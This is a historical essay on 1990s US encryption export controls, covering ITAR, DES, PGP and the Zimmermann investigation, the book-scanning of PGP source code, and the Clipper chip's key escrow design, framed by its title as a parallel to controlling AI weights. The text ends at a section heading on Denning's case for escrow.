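# US encryption export controls and the Clipper chip in the 1990s, and what they suggest about controlling AI code and weights

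## Encryption and arms-export law up to 1991

For most of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. The government gave up most of these controls by January 2000. People who argue about artificial intelligence often cite the episode because a trained AI model is also a file that its holder can copy and send anywhere at almost no cost.

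### Keys and algorithms

Encryption uses a fixed procedure, the algorithm, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext that only someone with the right key can turn back. In symmetric encryption, the sender and recipient hold the same secret key. Suppose a firm in Chicago wants to send its Paris office a price of 4 over a line that a competitor can tap. If the algorithm is addition and the key is 9, Chicago sends 13 and Paris subtracts 9. Real symmetric algorithms scramble messages far more thoroughly, but the firm still has to get the key to Paris first without the competitor seeing it.

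Public-key encryption removes the need for a courier to deliver a secret key. The Paris office picks two prime numbers, say 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22. It then uses the primes to work out two more numbers, 3 and 7, chosen so that raising to one power can be reversed by raising to the other. It publishes 22 and 3 and keeps the 7 secret. To send the number 4, the Chicago office raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The Paris office raises 20 to the power 7, divides the result (1,280,000,000) by 22, and gets a remainder of 4. The competitor has seen 22, 3 and 20, and could work out the 7 by splitting 22 back into its primes. That is easy with 22, but nobody knows how to do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the number is several hundred digits long. Public-key encryption is slow, so most programs use it only to send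 a fresh symmetric key, and then encrypt the message itself with that key.

In both versions the competitor may know the algorithm but lacks the key, and if the algorithm is good, he can do no better than guess it. Publishing an algorithm tends to help the people who rely on it, because outside mathematicians can look for flaws before an enemy finds them. It also lets anyone use the algorithm, including a foreign army, and this is what worried the US government. The export controls were meant to keep other countries' secrets readable, and did little to protect American secrets from code-breakers.

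### How long a search takes

A symmetric key's length is measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the number of guesses needed to try every key. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of an encryption policy study requested by the Defense Department, describes a search by an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The student used a single $83,000 graphics computer to test about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, the search times are as follows.

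| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 80 bits | about 1.2 × 10^24 | about 46 billion years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.3 × 10^25 years |

Going from a 40-bit to a 56-bit key multiplies the work of trying every key by 65,536. Adding machines makes the search practical only for shorter keys. A million such computers could try every 56-bit key in about a day, and on average would find the right one in half that time. A 56-bit key could therefore keep out a business rival but not a government with a large enough budget. The same million machines would need roughly a billion times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

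Strong encryption is encryption that no known attacker can break by trying every key, which in the 1990s meant symmetric keys of roughly 80 bits or longer. The National Research Council used the term more loosely, for anything stronger than the 40-bit products that the government allowed to be exported under lighter rules from 1992. Public keys have to be much longer for the same protection, because an attacker tries to break them by factoring a number instead of trying every key.

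### Cryptography becomes public

Until the 1970s, few Americans worked on cryptography outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. A small commercial market existed. But the government classified the most advanced techniques and kept them mainly for military, diplomatic and intelligence use, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the study that contains the export chapter.

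The government itself made the first large breach in 1975, when the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a common encryption algorithm for unclassified federal data and recommended it to businesses too. IBM had developed the algorithm, which became an official standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key but the standard had a 56-bit key, and critics suspected that the NSA had weakened it on purpose. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), citing declassified NSA papers in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and that the two sides settled on 56. Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director from 1977, publicly called the charge of tampering "totally false" in 1979. He has since said the aim was a cipher that would protect people and companies from competitors but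 not from a country determined to break it, and calculations put the strength of a 56-bit key at about that level.

The suspicion was only partly right. The National Research Council points out that other changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES against a method of attack that few people outside the agency then knew. IBM could not say so at the time. It told the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated in the late 1970s, that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked IBM not to disclose it. Businesses adopted the standard, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

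University research also weakened the government's control over encryption, and the government had no part in designing the systems it produced. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which set out the principle of public-key encryption. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned the idea into RSA, the system used in the Chicago and Paris example. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, the three men offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people wrote in. The NSA had an early chance to intervene when it reviewed the National Science Foundation grant that paid for Rivest's work, but it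 approved the grant. According to its internal history, his proposal was too general for anyone to foresee the result.

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. The professional society had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that articles and talks on encryption might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, and that the authors and the society could be prosecuted. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Meyer gave only his home address. Reporters for *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. The National Research Council describes the warning as unofficial, and nothing in these accounts shows that the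 agency ordered it.

Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who replied three days before the symposium. Schwartz thought publication would not in itself break the law. The only statute that worried him was the Arms Export Control Act, which could be read broadly enough to count a public lecture as an export, but he doubted that a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge. He added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to prison for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had papers on the programme. On Schwartz's advice, they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had tenure and a university salary, read the papers for them, and no one was prosecuted.

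Inman then tried other ways to control the field. An internal panel gave him three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He sought a law modeled on the one that governs atomic secrets, but Congress had no interest in it. The NSA did obtain a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later lifted. That left a voluntary scheme, begun in 1980, under which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The National Research Council found that the agency had asked for only a few changes and that the scheme had no lasting chilling effect on research. In 1996 the Council described the scheme as still running, but Inman recalled that it fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. By the early 1980s the mathematics was public and the government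 had no practical way to make it secret again, though it could still try to control products.

### The government's reasons

The main reason was signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications. The fullest public statement of this reason to a court is the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1996), filed in a case that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had brought over his own encryption program. Government lawyers pointed to the Second World War, when the Allies' ability to read German and Japanese ciphers shortened the fighting and saved lives. They argued that military commanders and policymakers still depended on intercepts at short notice, and that encryption in the hands of foreign targets could cripple the NSA's work. Hellman had granted the wartime point in his memo to Schwartz, but he objected that by the 1970s there was also a commercial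 need for encryption, which had not existed in the 1940s, and that weak commercial encryption itself threatened national security.

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would shrink in the long run whatever they did. The council's committee concluded that the export controls had two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, and they gave the government information, because a company that wanted an export licence had to show how its product worked. The licence negotiations also gave officials a chance to influence the design. Controls of this kind can serve these purposes for years despite large gaps, so the existence of good encryption abroad does not prove that they failed.

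Police worried instead that encryption would defeat wiretaps. When a judge authorises a wiretap, the telephone company can connect the line, but if the callers encrypt their conversation, the officers hear only noise. This was a marginal problem in the 1970s. Inman remembers that the only early buyers of encryption, apart from governments, were drug dealers. The problem became pressing in 1992, when AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the general market, and the government responded with the Clipper chip. Export law was poorly suited to this problem because most suspects whom American police tap are in America.

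Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and companies took up the academics' ideas much more slowly than he had expected, so interception suffered less than he had feared. If he faced the decision again, he said, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption into a form that protected American companies. He was speaking with hindsight, after decades of computer theft, and his answer does not show that the fear was unreasonable in 1977.

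### How arms law reached software

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President control the import and export of "defense articles" and "defense services" and decide what counts as either. The President delegated this authority to the Secretary of State, whose department administers the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR) and, with the Defense Department's agreement, decides what goes on the US Munitions List. The list put encryption in Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment". In the 1992 text of ITAR, paragraph (b)(1) of that category covered cryptographic systems, equipment, circuits, components "or software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality" of information, so it covered a program on the same terms as a cipher machine.

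ITAR controlled encryption products according to what they could do, regardless of the buyer's intended use, so it treated a program for encrypting a dentist's patient files the same as one for an army. Exceptions covered cash machines and other equipment restricted to banking transactions, products that only checked passwords, and products that only verified that nobody had altered a message. Apart from the banking equipment, these products did not use cryptography to hide the content of messages, and hidden content was what concerned the NSA.

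Anyone exporting an item still on the list first needed a specific decision from the State Department. The Commerce Department controlled most civilian goods with possible military uses under a separate, less strict system, the Export Administration Regulations. The National Research Council compared the two systems. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and could refuse only on narrow grounds. The law also required it to consider whether foreigners could already buy an equivalent elsewhere, and courts could review its decisions. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on general grounds of national interest, and did not have to consider foreign competitors. Courts did not review its licensing decisions.

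The choice of list therefore mattered a great deal, and a maker who was unsure which one covered a product could file a commodity jurisdiction request. This was a letter in five copies, with brochures or specifications, asking the State Department whether the product was on the Munitions List. The department consulted Commerce and Defense before answering, and the NSA advised on encryption. The procedure was optional, but a favourable answer moved the product to Commerce. The government gradually relaxed its controls through the 1980s. Before 1983 every encryption export needed its own licence. That year the State Department began to allow a single licence to cover many users, and by 1990 products that did not conceal messages had moved to Commerce. Some mass-market software that did conceal them could also move, case by case. Most encryption products stayed on the Munitions List until the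 end of 1996, when the government transferred commercial encryption to Commerce.

Breaking the rules was a crime. Stanford University's *Export Controls*, an undated compliance page for its researchers, lists a maximum criminal penalty for an individual of $1 million, ten years in prison, or both for each violation, plus civil fines. The maximum in 1991 may have been different. A conviction also generally disqualified the offender from future licences.

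Under these rules, Americans could still write, sell, buy and use encryption of any strength inside the United States, import it freely, and generally send it to Canada for use there. The Department of Justice told the court in 1996 that the government did not seek to stop Bernstein from publishing or teaching his software in the country. The text of ITAR did require businesses that manufactured defence articles to register with the State Department, even if they never exported any.

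It was unclear whether posting encryption software on the Internet counted as exporting it. ITAR defined export as sending or taking a defence article out of the United States "in any manner". The drafters were presumably thinking of physical shipments and luggage, but the wording covered any method. Someone who puts a file on an Internet server does not send it to anyone, but a user in Oslo can download it as easily as one in Ohio, with no sign from the server that the file has left the country. In 1991 no court had ruled on the question. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum and Order* (1996), a ruling at one stage of Bernstein's case, accepted that posting software online could amount to sending it abroad under the rule. Even in 1996, the National Research Council listed giving away encryption software over the Internet among the acts that citizens,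 universities and companies could not tell were legal or not.

Publishing an encryption program did not exempt it from export control under ITAR. The regulations exempted information in the public domain, meaning anything that people could find in bookshops, by subscription or in public libraries, but the exemption applied only to "technical data", which is information about defence articles, such as blueprints and instructions. Most software counted as technical data, except software that the Munitions List specifically named, and Category XIII(b) named cryptographic software. An encryption program was therefore itself a defence article, like a rifle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this reading apparent from the text and noted that neither side seemed to dispute it.

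The government controlled written descriptions of the same algorithm less strictly. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld the controls on technical data on condition that they covered only information significantly and directly related to items on the Munitions List. In a February 1980 newsletter, the State Department said that the rules did not cover general mathematics or basic theoretical research, and did not require review before publication in the United States. It maintained, however, that a talk disclosing cryptologic technical data to foreigners needed prior approval. The National Research Council observed that the government mostly did not enforce these provisions, though they were broad enough to put people in jeopardy without their knowing it. Researchers could thus publish an algorithm in a journal with subscribers all over the world, but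 they needed a licence to export a working program that implemented it, even if they had already released the program free to everyone in the United States.

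## PGP and the investigation of its author, 1991–1996

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, gave away an encryption program for personal computers called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. People used it mainly to encrypt email. Copies soon left the United States without an export licence, and by 1993 a federal grand jury was investigating whether anyone had broken the arms-export law.

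### How PGP worked

PGP combined symmetric and public-key encryption in the usual way, and added a means of proving who had sent a message. Suppose the Chicago office wants to send the Paris office a contract. Both offices have PGP, and each has given the other its public key. Chicago's copy of the program then takes these steps:

1. It reduces the contract to a short number called a hash. Changing a single comma in the contract gives a different hash.
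2. It encrypts the hash with Chicago's private key. The result is Chicago's signature, and the program attaches it to the contract.
3. It compresses the contract and the signature. This has to happen before encryption, because encrypted text has no patterns left to compress.
4. It makes up a random symmetric key for this message only and encrypts the compressed file with it.
5. It encrypts the symmetric key with Paris's public key, and sends the encrypted key and the encrypted file together.

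Paris's copy of PGP decrypts the symmetric key with the Paris private key, then uses the symmetric key to decrypt the contract and signature. It recovers the hash from the signature with Chicago's public key, computes its own hash of the contract, and compares the two. If they match, the contract came from someone who holds Chicago's private key, and nobody altered it on the way.

The small numbers from the earlier example also work for signatures. The Paris office published 22 and 3 and kept 7 secret. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the office raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divide by 22 and check that the remainder is 4, the same as the hash. With a number several hundred digits long in place of 22, only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes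 this check.

A forger could still publish his own key under Chicago's name. PGP therefore let users sign one another's public keys to vouch for them, and each user decided whose signatures to trust.

The algorithms in PGP 2.6.2 came from published research. It used RSA for keys and signatures, IDEA to encrypt messages, MD5 for hashing and ZIP for compression, as Zimmermann explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995). IDEA has a 128-bit key, which allows far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. The first version of PGP was much weaker. It used Bass-O-Matic, an insecure cipher that Zimmermann had invented himself, as the journalist Simson Garfinkel recounted in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*. But Zimmermann had released the source code with the program, so other programmers were able to replace the cipher in version 2.0.

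### Release and spread

Zimmermann had been preparing such a program since 1986, when another programmer, Charlie Merritt, spent a week in Boulder teaching him how to do RSA's arithmetic quickly on a small computer. He hurried because of a clause in a Senate crime bill, *Senate Bill 266* (1991). The clause stated a "sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment should let the government obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorised it. Garfinkel reports that Senator Joseph Biden insisted on the clause, and that many readers read it as a ban on encryption that the FBI could not break.

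The bill would not have banned anything, because a sense of Congress is a statement of opinion. The official description in the Congressional Record made clear that the section would not change the wiretap laws. Zimmermann acknowledged this in the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, which he later gave in support of Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit. But he feared that a binding version would follow, and wanted the public to have encryption before it became illegal. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he says in Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*. He missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program. According to his 1995 preface, objections from civil liberties groups defeated the clause soon after PGP appeared.

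Zimmermann sent the program to two friends on 5 June 1991, as he recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), and did not post it to the Internet himself. Allan Hoeltje put it on Peacenet, an Internet service whose members included political activists in many countries. Kelly Goen posted it to many dial-up bulletin boards around the United States and to a source code newsgroup on Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passes new posts on to others. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet post "US only". Zimmermann thought that the tag controlled where the post went, but it was only advisory and did little to stop computers from passing the post on.

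Nobody seems to have recorded when the first copy reached another country. *Liason's editorial about PGP*, on a site that supported Zimmermann's defence, claims that word of the program spread everywhere "within hours", but it also says that Zimmermann uploaded the program himself. Better evidence is Garfinkel's account that an international group of programmers began rewriting PGP in the autumn of 1991, which means foreigners had the source code within a few months at most. The group released version 2.0 in September 1992, in about ten languages. Zimmermann designed parts of it, but Wired's *Pretty Good Privacy Gets Pretty Legal* (1994) reports that it was released in the Netherlands. Americans could import it freely, so the first PGP with a sound cipher came into the United States from abroad. The version that had leaked out of the country in 1991 was insecure.

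Markoff (1993) reported in the New York Times article *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* that people were using PGP on thousands of computers by September 1993. Police complained that it let criminals hide evidence. Zimmermann told the court that Amnesty International used it and that it protected witnesses to abuses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. PGP users were a small minority of people with email, and a later usability study found that most beginners could not use the program correctly.

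### The patent dispute

PGP was in legal trouble inside the United States well before the export investigation began. MIT owned a patent on the RSA algorithm and had licensed it exclusively to RSA Data Security. Zimmermann had asked the company's president, Jim Bidzos, for a free licence, but Bidzos refused because other firms had paid for theirs. Zimmermann released the program without one, and Bidzos called him "an intellectual property thief".

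According to Wired, the two men then reached an agreement of sorts: Bidzos would not sue if Zimmermann stopped distributing PGP in the United States. Bidzos also pressed universities and online services such as CompuServe to delete their copies. But the patent had no force outside the country, so he could do nothing about copies on servers in Europe and Australia, and Americans kept downloading the program from them. The patent thus made PGP risky to use only in the United States, whereas export law allowed Americans to use it but not to send it to foreigners.

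In March 1994 Bidzos's company, RSA Data Security, released a new version of RSAREF, a free toolkit that came with a licence to use the RSA algorithm for non-commercial purposes. Jeffrey Schiller and James Bruce at MIT saw that PGP could use the toolkit and so be covered by its licence. Zimmermann replaced his own RSA code in the current European version with the toolkit's, and in May MIT announced the result as PGP 2.5.

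Bidzos objected that version 2.5 could exchange messages with older, unlicensed copies, and so would encourage people to keep using those copies. Two weeks later MIT replaced it with version 2.6, which from 1 September 1994 would produce messages that the old copies could not read. Bidzos accepted this, and from then on Americans could use PGP for non-commercial purposes without fear of a lawsuit. Businesses could buy a licensed version from ViaCrypt, a company in Phoenix. MIT meant its edition for Americans only, but copies of version 2.6 soon reached Europe.

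### The export investigation

The Customs Service, which investigated breaches of the export rules, took an interest in PGP shortly after version 2.0 came out. Its agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask how the program had left the country, according to Reason's *Code Blues*. That September a grand jury in San Jose, California, demanded records from ViaCrypt and from Austin Code Works, a Texas company that sold a version of PGP for software developers to build into their own programs. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence and decides whether to bring charges, and it can order people to hand over documents. Leonard Mikus, ViaCrypt's president, called the inquiry "a fishing expedition", and both companies told Markoff they had no plans to sell abroad.

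Zimmermann said officials had told him he was the main target. In November 1994 Customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he came home from a speaking tour in Europe. In his declaration he says they questioned him about the case and refused his repeated requests for a lawyer, although they knew he had one. Early the next year members of his defence team travelled to San Jose to argue against an indictment. The prosecutor, William Keane, listened carefully and promised to consider their arguments, according to *Zimmermann* (1995), a notice to supporters.

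PGP had undoubtedly left the country, but ITAR's broad definition of export did not settle who had exported it. Zimmermann had given the program to friends, and Goen had posted it to a newsgroup, from which other people's computers automatically carried it abroad. Danny Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Reason that under the current interpretation, merely posting encryption software was equivalent to exporting it. On a narrower reading, the exporter was whoever moved a copy across the border, who might be a student in Oslo beyond the reach of an American court.

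At a trial, the defence could have presented the "US only" tag as an attempt to keep PGP in the United States, and the prosecution could have presented it as proof that Zimmermann knew the program was not supposed to leave.

On 11 January 1996 Keane wrote to Zimmermann's lead lawyer, Philip Dubois, that the investigation was closed and that he would not prosecute Zimmermann over the June 1991 posting to Usenet. The US Attorney announced the same day that his office would not prosecute anyone else over the posting, and refused to explain why. Keane had first consulted the Justice Department and other officials, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," he told the Wall Street Journal, in a passage that McCullagh (1996) forwarded to a mailing list.

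In *News Release* (1996), Dubois guessed at why the government had not prosecuted his client. Perhaps his client had broken no law. Perhaps the government feared that a judge would rule that posting a program on an American computer was not export, or would strike down the export law altogether. It might also have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens may communicate in private. Dubois also disclosed that a second person, whom he did not name, had been under investigation. He warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal and that they would probably face prosecution if they tried it.

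Any of these guesses could be right, since no prosecutor has given the reason and the case never reached a court. The outcome therefore does not show that Zimmermann acted lawfully or that the government thought it would lose, because prosecutors also drop cases they could win. Keane's letter covered only the 1991 posting of version 1.0 and did not mention the help Zimmermann had given to the foreign programmers of version 2.0. The 1996 ruling in Bernstein's case shows that the theory that posting a program amounts to exporting it was at least arguable.

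The investigation affected Zimmermann and a fellow PGP developer even though no charges were filed. Zimmermann's lawyers worked mostly for free, but he spent three years under threat of prison. In 1994 he left Hal Finney, an American who had worked on version 2.0, off his list of contributors. He later explained that naming Finney had not been safe while Finney lived within reach of US prosecutors. Zimmermann also believed that the case made PGP more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour and a lot of press attention. He had an interest in thinking so, but there is no sign that the investigation slowed the program's spread.

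### The printed editions

While the grand jury was still investigating, Zimmermann found a way to test the export rules openly. In mid-1994 he met Robert Prior, an editor at MIT Press, at a computer conference, as Prior recalled in *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*. They discussed a book that Zimmermann wanted to contain every line of PGP's source code, in a typeface that a scanner could read. Anyone who bought it could scan the pages, convert them to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software, and compile the text into a working program.

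The plan relied on the government's recent distinction between printed code and code on disk. In March 1994 the U.S. State Department ruled that a cryptography textbook with printed source code was in the public domain and free of its controls, but two months later it classed a disk of the code as a defence article. Zimmermann thought officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could get in a public library.

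On 24 January 1995, MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that Zimmermann's book was also exempt from export controls. It told the department that the book contained all the code for a full working copy of PGP and that a reader could scan and compile it. When the department did not answer, the Press wrote again and gave it ten days to object before publication. The Press published *PGP: Source Code and Internals* in March at $55. In July 1996, Hal Abelson (1996), a professor at MIT, wrote that the department had still not replied. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on what to say.

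Distributors sold the book abroad regardless. In September 1995 Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) that his students had scanned it. He was keeping the images and every intermediate file so he could prove that his copy came from the book, not an illegal download. He had not yet decided to publish the result, because he was still trying to find out whether German law allowed it.

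Volunteers used the method on a larger scale for PGP 5.0, which Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc., released in June 1997. By then the Commerce Department had taken over export controls on commercial encryption, and its regulations stated that they did not cover printed source code. The company printed the code in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, who ran an international PGP website from the University of Oslo, had the books brought to Norway and scanned.

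Correcting the scans took much longer than making them. Schumacher's team recruited proof-readers outside the United States and gave them 100 pages each, along with scripts that used checksums printed in the book to detect errors, according to Green's (1997) call for volunteers. A checksum is a short code calculated from a piece of text, so a mismatch shows that the scanner has misread something. One proof-reader, Antonomasia (1997), wrote in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that common faults arose because the OCR software expected ordinary prose and changed "cfb" to "cib", nobody could tell a tab from a row of spaces on paper, and some of the checksums came out wrong. About 20 people finished the last pages over a weekend at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands, and on 11 August the complete source code was on the Oslo website.

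According to the team's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), the work involved more than 70 people and took over 1,000 hours, or about ten minutes a page. For the next edition, PGP 5.5, Schumacher and Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University scanned and corrected about 5,000 pages by themselves between Christmas and 5 January. Nijssen, whose explanation appears in Camphausen (1998), *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, said this took roughly 100 hours. He credited the faster pace to a sheet feeder, a better repair program, and books in which PGP Inc. had printed visible marks for tabs and extra spaces. Two people with a good scanner could now take a legally exported book and, in less than two weeks, recover source code that was illegal to export on disk.

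Foreigners did not need the books to get PGP. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* noted that MIT's American edition of version 5.0 was already on a Dutch server while Schumacher's team was still scanning, presumably after someone had exported it illegally. The volunteers were producing a copy obtained without breaking American law, which mattered mostly to companies and people who ran public websites. Their work shows that a complete program could be exported under the paper exemption, but not how much a ban on printed code would have achieved, because PGP had already been abroad for six years.

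The lawful copy had commercial value. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought PGP Inc., began selling the scanned version outside the United States through its Dutch affiliate, as Rodger (1998) reported in *PGP to be sold abroad*. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, wanted the sales investigated. He argued that American rules on re-export from one foreign country to another applied if at least 25 per cent of the product was American. Cindy Cohn, Bernstein's lawyer, replied that a book that left the country as protected speech could not become a controlled export once it was abroad. The volunteers were still scanning in February 1999, when Schumacher, by then using the surname Ytteborg, announced the source code of PGP 6.0.2. In the message, *Need help compiling PGP 6.0.2i* (1999), he asked whether anyone could turn it into a working program,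 because he lacked some of the necessary tools.

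## The Clipper chip, 1993–1996

The TSD-3600D, the encrypted telephone that AT&T announced in 1992, was a box that plugged into an ordinary telephone between the handset and the base. It digitized the caller's voice, encrypted it with DES and sent it to a matching box at the other end. The boxes agreed on a new key for each call, and each displayed four characters calculated from that key. If the callers read their characters aloud and both sets were the same, nobody was intercepting the call by impersonating each caller to the other.

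Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time of these events, described the government's response in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The NSA hurriedly drew up a different encryption system that left a way in for wiretaps, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead of DES. AT&T recalled the DES boxes, which soon disappeared from the market.

The NSA had begun work on the idea before AT&T's announcement. John Podesta, an assistant to President Clinton, told critics in July 1993 that the government had awarded the contract for the chip's logic design in late 1991. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) told a Senate subcommittee in written answers that the concept had been in development for about five years. AT&T's phone probably forced the government to bring its plan forward.

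### A voluntary scheme

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the new system and its main component, the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls more strongly than DES, and two agencies would hold the key to every chip. In this arrangement, called key escrow, a third party holds keys so that authorised officials can decrypt. According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the Attorney General would ask manufacturers to install the chip, but no law would require them to.

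The government hoped to create a market by buying the phones itself. AT&T's new model sold for over $1,000, and the government promised to buy several thousand devices, partly with money confiscated from criminals. NIST, whose predecessor had issued DES, would also write a federal standard so that other departments could order escrowed equipment. Podesta explained that private customers had tended to follow the government's lead in buying encryption. He saw little sense in the government promoting another standard that would defeat its own wiretaps once the public adopted it.

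Clipper products would also be easier to export. At first the administration offered only case-by-case licences, mainly for American firms that wanted to protect their own calls abroad. In February 1994 the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced procedures for exporting the products to most countries. Other strong encryption remained tightly controlled, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell the same secure phone everywhere had a reason to choose Clipper.

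Many people doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. In questions and answers published in April 1993, the White House addressed whether it would restrict other encryption if Clipper did not solve the problem. It called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review, and added that it was not saying Americans had a right to unbreakable commercial encryption. By July the review had gone far enough for Podesta to rule out new legislation, and the White House repeated the promise in February 1994.

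### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a symmetric cipher the NSA had designed for government communications. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than a DES key, so an attacker would have to try about 16.8 million times as many keys. The NSA kept the cipher secret. If it had published Skipjack, anyone, including foreign adversaries, could have written a program that used it without giving the government a key. The government instead invited five outside cryptographers to examine the cipher, and in July 1993 they reported no significant risk that it contained a hidden weakness or would be broken by any known attack.

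Because Skipjack was secret, it could exist only inside hardware that was difficult to take apart. VLSI Technology manufactured the chips, and Mykotronx, a California company, programmed them. During programming, each chip received a serial number, a permanent secret number called its unit key, and the family key, which was the same in every chip. The chips encrypted each conversation with a separate session key, which the two phones newly agreed on at the start of the call.

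Before the conversation began, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, so that the government could recover the session key. The LEAF had three parts.

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | 32 bits | The serial number of the sending chip |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The key for this call, encrypted with the sending chip's unit key |
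| Checksum | 16 bits | A short code for testing whether the LEAF was valid |

The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key before sending it. Someone who stole the family key could read the serial number but not the session key, which was also encrypted with the unit key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a LEAF with a correct checksum.

Two escrow agencies each held one component of every unit key, and neither component was useful alone. Suppose a unit key is four bits long, 1011. A computer picks a random component, say 0110, for the first agency. It compares this with the unit key bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101 for the second agency. Comparing 0110 with 1101 the same way gives back 1011. An official who has only 0110 has learned nothing about the key, because every four-bit key is still possible. In the real system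 both components were 80 bits long. If the government had cut each unit key in half instead, a dishonest official with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess, and the MIT student's computer could have tried that many keys in 15 days.

In February 1994 the administration announced that the two agencies would be NIST itself and a Treasury division that ran automated systems. Both were part of the executive branch, as was the FBI.

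### From court order to plaintext

*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Denning and Smid, gives the fullest description of a Clipper wiretap. Suppose the FBI is investigating a smuggler who owns a Clipper phone. Investigators need a court order, as they would for any other phone, and they take it to the telephone company. The company connects the line to a monitoring room, where the investigators hear only noise. They feed the signal into a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board that contains the family key. The processor removes the outer layer of the LEAF and displays the serial number of the smuggler's chip, but the investigators still cannot understand the call.

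The investigators now send a certification to both escrow agencies. It lists the investigating agency, the legal authority for the wiretap, the date when that authority expires, and the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypt processor. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is lawful. At each escrow agency, two officers open a safe that neither can open alone, copy the chip's component onto a floppy disk and carry it to the monitoring room.

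The decrypt processor combines the two components into the unit key. It uses the unit key to decrypt the session key in the LEAF, and then the session key to decrypt the conversation. The smuggler and the person he is calling share a session key, so the FBI needs only the unit key from his chip to hear both of them. The unit key also decrypts any calls that the investigators recorded while they waited. When the court order expires, they must erase the unit key and confirm this to both escrow agencies. If an agency receives no confirmation, it reports the matter to the Justice Department.

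In mid-1994 much of this was still a plan. The government had one prototype decrypt processor and had not yet released a key for a real wiretap. It intended to replace the floppy disks with electronic transfers, so that investigators could start listening within two hours of sending the certification.

Erasing the key properly mattered because the unit key never changed. Anyone who kept a copy could decrypt any recordings of the phone's past calls, and all its future calls. A company pointed this out when NIST asked for comments on the standard. NIST answered that administrative procedures would control the use of unit keys and that later chips could have technical controls. NIST could not let owners change the keys, because they could then have escaped escrow.

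### Denning's case for escrow

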